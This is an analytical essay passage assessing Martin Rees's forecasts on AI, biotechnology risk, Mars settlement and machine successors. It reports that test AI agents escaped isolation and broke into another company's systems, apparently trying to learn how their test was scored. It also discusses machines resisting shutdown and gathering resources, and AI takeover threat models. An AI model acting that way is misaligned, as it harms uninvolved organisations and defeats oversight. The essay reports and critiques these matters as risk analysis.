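This argument has two weaknesses. The first is that a machine doesn't need to be aggressive to be dangerous. A machine that pursues almost any goal hard enough has a reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off, since both make success more likely. The book already contains this idea in its warning against machines that pursue a goal obsessively. But when his interviewer asked about an AI that was extremely competent and badly programmed, Rees talked about credit ratings, prison sentences and the hacking of driverless cars.

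The other weakness is the word "design". Engineers design the training process, but training then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which is closer to breeding than to design. Rees had stressed that AlphaGo's makers did not know how it chose its moves. Engineers who cannot explain how a machine makes decisions have no way to be sure they have designed it to be peaceful.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known scientist to rank AI among the gravest dangers. He told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. He argues that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and that people are about to create something smarter than themselves. This argument applies even if the machine isn't aggressive and no person intends harm. Unlike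 an engineered virus, a superintelligent machine could plan ahead and anticipate its victims' attempts to stop it.

Rees's belief that progress would be slow has also lost some support. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI follow human intentions, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. But by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

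Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only about 3 per cent of AI researchers raised an existential threat when asked what worried them most, although a larger group mentioned the control of future systems. The question measured what came to mind first, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might still answer "misinformation" because it is happening now.

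In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the same superforecasters estimated both dangers, which allows a more direct comparison. They put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for an engineered pathogen. For extinction, the figures were about 0.4 per cent and 0.01 per cent. So even people who thought both dangers unlikely considered AI the greater one, and the ratio between their estimates was much larger for extinction.

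That pattern suggests how Rees and Hinton could both be partly right. Rees worried mostly about disasters from which some people would recover, and in the near future engineered viruses may well be more likely than AI to cause one. Hinton's case is strongest for existential risk in the strict sense, because a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone, while a pandemic would probably leave survivors. The two dangers also overlap. Daniel Holz, who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, told Feder that worries about AI generally concern "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command or cyberattacks.

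### Neither error nor terror

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and no malicious person was involved.

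The case doesn't fit well with Rees's remark to the Carnegie Council that new technologies allow a few people to cause a global catastrophe "by error or by design". OpenAI's staff did make errors, as in a laboratory leak, because the agents were supposed to be isolated. But unlike a leaked virus, the agents looked for a way out and chose their targets and methods themselves. Better containment would help in both cases, but AI developers must also change what the system tries to do.

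It also happened at a large, well-known company, whereas Rees expected the worst trouble from obscure people whom nobody was watching. His categories would need a third kind of danger, harm that a machine causes while pursuing its own goal. The book had already described that possibility, but Rees left it out when he sorted the century's dangers for interviewers. In *Physics Today* in August 2026, he still spoke of catastrophes caused by "error or terror".

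The break-in is evidence against the claim that machines need a history of violent competition to attack anyone. It is much weaker evidence that AI could take over the world, because breaking into a company is far easier than defeating every attempt to regain control.

### Could anyone enforce rules on AI?

Rees thought nuclear weapons were easier to police than viruses because they need large facilities. In this respect, the most advanced AI models are more like nuclear weapons. Training one takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a data centre too big to hide easily, and only a few companies can afford it. Governments could therefore limit such training if the main countries agreed. Inspectors would have to look inside the data centres, though, because the same chips also run ordinary services.

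The comparison with biotechnology fits much better once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can copy the weights, after which nobody can recall them. Users can also remove safeguards with a little more training. Most hobbyists can't yet afford the hardware to run the largest published models, but hardware is getting cheaper and smaller models are improving.

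Rules on AI therefore have to take effect before a model is published, while there are still only a few developers to inspect. Because there are so few, governments have a better chance of enforcing these rules than Rees thought they had with rules on viruses. That chance will shrink if training a dangerous model becomes cheap enough for thousands of groups.

Rees did not make this comparison in 2018. He came closest when he discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. He noted that the heads of about a hundred companies had asked the United Nations in 2017 to outlaw them, but he doubted that a treaty would work, because countries might develop such weapons out of fear that others would. He also thought the companies' agreement on safe AI might weaken once AI became hugely profitable. Both problems come from motives, so they would remain even if inspectors could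 find every data centre.

Some people now want an outright ban on superintelligence. They include a former British defence secretary who once considered nuclear war the greatest danger facing humanity, and who makes his case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. As long as superintelligence needs enormous data centres, a ban on it would be easier to police than a ban on dangerous viruses.

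### Rees's views since 2018

Rees has hardly changed his ranking. In the preface to the 2021 paperback, he listed disasters the world was neglecting after COVID-19, including a massive cyberattack, bioerror, bioterror and accidental nuclear war. He did not include an AI takeover. A podcast summary on CSER's website lists AI among the existential risks he considers foremost, but that is the interviewer's description.

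Rees told Keen On America, in an interview released the day after the programme's conversation with Hinton, that he was "very skeptical" that AI would take over. He was more worried that people would come to depend on worldwide networks for electricity and the internet. He thought society could collapse within two or three days if an attack or a malfunction brought those networks down. He also said the chance of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was perhaps higher than ever. The title of another interview, The Trajectory's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, shows that he does take the idea of machines replacing humans seriously, though for the more distant future.

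Rees's fear about networks gives him more reason to worry about AI than he seems to acknowledge. An AI agent could shut down an electricity grid without being superintelligent or wanting power. It would need only enough skill to get into the control systems and a task that led it there. The agents in the July 2026 incident had already broken into a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

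## Life after humans, from Mars to electronic minds

Rees told AI developers to avoid any situation in which a machine takes over, yet in the same book he looked forward to machines spreading through the galaxy. He reconciled these views by treating Earth and space differently. He wanted people to stay in control on Earth, but said in his April 2019 lecture that the dominance of robots in space "should worry us less".

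In Rees's scenario, robots leave governments with little practical reason to send astronauts into space, but adventurers still go on privately funded trips. By 2100, a few of them are living on Mars. They are badly adapted to the planet and out of reach of regulators, so they use genetic engineering and electronic implants to change themselves and their children. Some of their descendants become wholly electronic and leave Mars for other stars.

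Rees's forecasts about robots and private spaceflight extend existing trends. His forecast of a settlement by 2100 is much bolder, and he usually said only that one "may" exist by then. The redesign of human beings and their conversion into machines are conjectures, because nobody knows how to do either. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a one in three chance of happening.

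### Robots, adventurers and the space shuttle

The case for robots is the best supported part of Rees's argument. The New Horizons probe sent back clear pictures of Pluto in 2015 using technology from the 1990s, and electronics have improved greatly since then. Rees expected swarms of small probes to explore the whole solar system this century, and robots to build giant telescopes and solar collectors in orbit. Astronauts need air, water, food and protection from radiation, and robots are better suited to journeys of many years.

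In 2018 Rees conceded that a rover might miss things a geologist would notice. In *The Future of Spaceflight*, a speech from May 2024, he said he expected AI to close that gap within 10 or 20 years. By then he and the astrophysicist Donald Goldsmith had written a book against sending people into space, which they discussed in Science Friday's *The End Of Astronauts*.

Rees used the space shuttle to explain why governments should leave human spaceflight to private companies. The shuttle flew 135 times and failed twice, in 1986 and 2003, killing seven people each time. That is a failure rate of about 1.5 per cent, which he said many test pilots and adventurers would accept. But NASA had presented the shuttle as safe enough for a schoolteacher, so each loss was a national trauma, followed by a long pause and expensive attempts to reduce the risk. He thought the same caution could push the cost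 of a NASA round trip to Mars to a trillion dollars. A private company could send people more cheaply by using volunteers who accepted more danger, some perhaps on one-way tickets.

In FUTURES Podcast's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, a 2020 interview, Rees imagined adventurers going even with a 10 or 20 per cent chance of failure. That might be tolerable for one expedition, but a settlement needs many flights. If each flight has a 10 per cent chance of failure, the chance of losing at least one crew in 20 flights is 88 per cent. Rees wanted companies to sell such trips as dangerous sport and never as "space tourism", so that deaths would not come as a shock. Sponsors might still stop paying after several deaths.

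Private money has also been less dependable than Rees hoped. When the Future of Life Institute interviewed him in 2018, the Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa had just booked a SpaceX flight around the Moon for 2023. Rees thought people should cheer such adventurers on. The rocket was not ready in time, and Maezawa cancelled the trip in 2024. SpaceX developed its crew capsule largely with NASA's money, so public and private spaceflight are less separate than Rees suggested.

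### Is Mars a refuge?

Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX, wants settlements on Mars partly as a backup in case of a disaster on Earth. Stephen Hawking, Rees's colleague at Cambridge, also urged humanity to spread to other worlds. Rees called it "a dangerous delusion" to think that people could solve Earth's problems by escaping them. Nowhere else in the solar system is as comfortable as the South Pole or the top of Everest, and hardly anyone wants to live there. He said that dealing with climate change would be "a doddle" (very easy) compared with terraforming Mars, which means altering its air and climate until people could live there unprotected.

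In Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, he was nevertheless enthusiastic about "a few thrill-seeking pioneers". He could consistently admire them without wanting large numbers of people to settle in space.

But a backup requires only a settlement that could survive if supplies from Earth stopped, not mass emigration. Rees's pioneers would need much the same independence to found a new species. In his 2019 lecture he described the possible bases of 2100 as "independent from the Earth". If he was right about that, they would provide the backup Musk wants.

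Such a backup would be extremely valuable by Rees's own reasoning. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape in 2020, he said that a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 90 per cent of people, because future generations would be lost. A self-sufficient settlement could prevent that loss, but when Carroll asked whether Mars was a good survival strategy, Rees said he was sceptical.

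A better defence of Rees's view is that the dangers he feared most could arrive within a decade or two, long before settlers on Mars could make their own medicines, machine parts and computer chips. A settlement might protect the species in later centuries, but that is no reason to take more risks on Earth this century.

### Redesigning the settlers

Gravity on Mars is about 38 per cent of Earth's, the air is far too thin to breathe, and nobody knows whether a child could grow up healthy there. Rees thought the settlers would therefore have a strong motive to redesign themselves, while people on Earth are already well adapted to it.

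Doctors can already use gene editing to correct some diseases caused by a single gene, but traits such as height and intelligence depend on thousands of genes. Rees told Carnegie Council that redesigning such traits would first require scientists to compare a huge number of genomes, perhaps with AI, to find which combination of genes produces the quality they want. They would then have to build a genome with that combination. In 2018 he was sure that both steps would be possible "by 2050 or a bit later", but two years later he told FUTURES Podcast that both were a long way off.

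Rees hoped that governments would restrict human enhancement on Earth. Medical progress in the last century made the world more equal, for instance by reducing infant deaths in poor countries. Enhancement might make it less equal, since the rich could buy biological advantages for their children. But he told Carroll that many treatments, such as heart transplants, began as risky experiments, and that people should perhaps not be too upset if a few tried to modify themselves.

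The weakest part of Rees's argument is the claim that these changes would happen first on Mars. It assumes that regulators can hold them back on Earth, which Rees himself thought impossible for biotechnology. The first person to break the rules is more likely to be in a well-equipped laboratory on Earth than in a settlement on Mars. Settlers who relied on deliveries from Earth would not be free of its governments either, because a government could stop the deliveries.

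Robin Hanson made a related objection in his Overcoming Bias review. He argued that most people and economic activity will stay on Earth for a long time because both benefit from being close together. Changes that made people more capable in space would usually give them an advantage on Earth too, so people in both places would face pressure to adopt them. He suspected that Rees set the changes in space to reassure readers who did not want to be affected by them.

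Rees's enthusiasm also relies heavily on the pioneers being volunteers. Their consent justifies letting adults risk their own lives, but it does not obviously justify experiments on their children, who would bear the consequences of any mistake without having agreed to go.

### From flesh to electronics

In the last step Rees described, the settlers' descendants would no longer be biological. He argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of living brains, and that humans may already be close to that limit, but that computers are not limited in this way. Electronic beings would not need an atmosphere, and might prefer weightlessness because they could build larger structures. If they could also repair themselves and live almost for ever, they could make voyages lasting millions of years.

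One way to become electronic would be to copy a human brain into a machine. Rees doubted that the copy would be the same person, because personality depends partly on a body and its senses. He asked Carroll's listeners whether they would be happy for the original to be destroyed if someone had made several copies. Whether a copy is the same person matters a great deal to anyone hoping to live for ever, but little to the long-term forecast, since the copy could travel to the stars either way.

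Engineers on Earth could build intelligent machines and launch them directly, so the machines would not have to descend from settlers. Rees (2017), in *Curtains For Us All?*, said that humans would probably give way to something electronic, and that genetically engineered people were a less likely successor. His conclusion is therefore more plausible than the route through Mars, particularly now that AI has advanced faster than he expected.

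### Evolution by design

In Darwinian evolution, small inherited differences arise by chance, and the useful ones spread because organisms that carry them leave more offspring. Rees said this process takes about a million years, or roughly 40,000 human generations, to produce a new species. Genetic engineers could change many genes at once and correct the result in the next generation. Machines could change faster still, because redesigning them would not require waiting for children to grow up.

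Rees called this "secular intelligent design". His estimates of the time needed to produce a new species varied from "centuries or even decades" to two or three centuries. Even at the slowest of these rates, a new species would emerge thousands of times faster than by natural selection. The Sun has about six billion years left, so he thought it was nonsense to imagine humans watching it die.

People today can read Greek and Roman literature and sympathise with the characters, because human nature has barely changed in 2,000 years. But Rees had "zero confidence" that the dominant minds a few centuries from now would have any emotional connection with us. They might have only an "algorithmic understanding" of human behaviour. Such a mind could predict that a parent would run into a burning house to save a child, without knowing what it is like to love one. Rees told FUTURES Podcast that he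 found this "slightly sad and scary".

Hanson expected much more continuity. He argued that people will tend to adopt changes that fit existing minds and institutions, because each change has to work alongside them. Today's AI models are trained on human writing, which gives his argument some support, although a model could write convincingly about grief without feeling any. His argument is weakest for a small group that leaves Earth and no longer has to fit in with anyone else.

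### Electronic life elsewhere

Rees applied the same timescales to the search for life on other planets. The Earth went about four billion years without technology. Living beings have had it for a few thousand years, and machines might then sustain it for billions. Astronomers are therefore unlikely to observe another planet during the short period when living beings have technology. They would find nothing artificial on a planet whose history was behind Earth's, and would probably find machines on one that was ahead.

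If living beings control technology on a typical planet for 10,000 years and machines then last for a billion years, astronomers who found technology there at a random moment would have about a one in 100,000 chance of finding living beings in charge. Rees thought a discovery was more likely to be an artefact drifting in space, perhaps from a long-dead civilisation, than a message meant for us.

The inference holds only if machines usually outlast their makers. If most civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing advanced technology, as Rees feared ours might, there may be few machines to find.

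It also raises the question of why none have come here. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a machine could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, and many stars are billions of years older than the Sun. Perhaps intelligent life is extremely rare, or machines do not want to travel. Rees also suggested that some minds might live quietly and use little energy, so nobody would notice them. Hanson doubted this, because active life that used more resources would tend to outcompete quiet life.

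### Would it matter if machines replaced us?

Rees compared humans trying to understand all of reality to a monkey trying to understand quantum theory. He thought some questions might go unanswered until better minds exist. In an interview excerpted by The Marginalian (2017), he hoped that "our successors have a better understanding of the world".

But Rees thought the worth of electronic minds would depend on whether they were conscious. Philosophers call something that behaves like a person but has no experiences a "zombie". In *On the Future* he wrote that a future of zombies would seem bleak, because nothing in it would enjoy or appreciate anything. If the machines were conscious, he asked, why should we not welcome their "future hegemony"? When he raised the idea in a newspaper article, some readers were delighted by the thought of deeper minds than ours, while others were sad that there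 might be nobody left to wonder at nature.

In an interview on The Trajectory, released on 1 August 2025, Rees turned that question into advice that humans should step aside if the machines are conscious. According to the programme's summary, he believes the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more varied future, rather than losing our species. The programme wrote the title and summary, which are blunter than the book.

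Consciousness alone cannot justify that advice. A conscious machine might be miserable or cruel, or might care only about copying itself, and a future full of such machines could be worse than an empty one.

There may also be no way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Rees acknowledged in 2017 that he knew only "by analogy" that other people were not zombies, since they resemble him and he has experiences. The analogy is strong between humans because they have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, but it is much weaker for a machine, especially one that has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings.

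Wrongly assuming that the machines are conscious would be far worse than wrongly doubting it. If people stepped aside for zombies, all experience might disappear from this part of the universe for good. The main harm in waiting, if the machines proved to be conscious, would be delay, provided people treated them decently in the meantime. Rees's own view of the future is a reason to be patient, since a thousand years is less than a five-millionth of the time he said the Earth has left.

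People now alive also have claims that don't depend on being the best minds. It would be wrong to evict a family because another family would enjoy the house more. Hanson pointed out that many people would strongly reject Rees's welcome for machine rule, and that Rees had not answered them. One reader replied under the review that humans should keep machines powerless enough to keep serving human interests. That goes too far if the machines can suffer, but people can object to being replaced without holding such an extreme view.

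How we judge "stepping aside" depends on what it means. In most of what Rees has written, people stay on Earth while their successors spread through space, which doesn't require anyone to die. He said he "certainly wouldn't wish for" such rapid changes on Earth. A gradual decline, in which people freely chose to have fewer children or become something else, would not wrong anyone in the same way as a violent takeover.

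This milder version fits his concern for a baby born today, who might live into the early twenty-second century, because Rees expected the new species to emerge over two or three centuries. But if machines able to replace humanity arrived in the next few decades, the baby would be among the people asked to give way to them. Rees would then have to decide whether he cared more about that child's life or the total value of the future. His argument about climate change, that a person's date of birth should not reduce their claims on us, gives no reason to sacrifice people already born for minds that do not yet exist.
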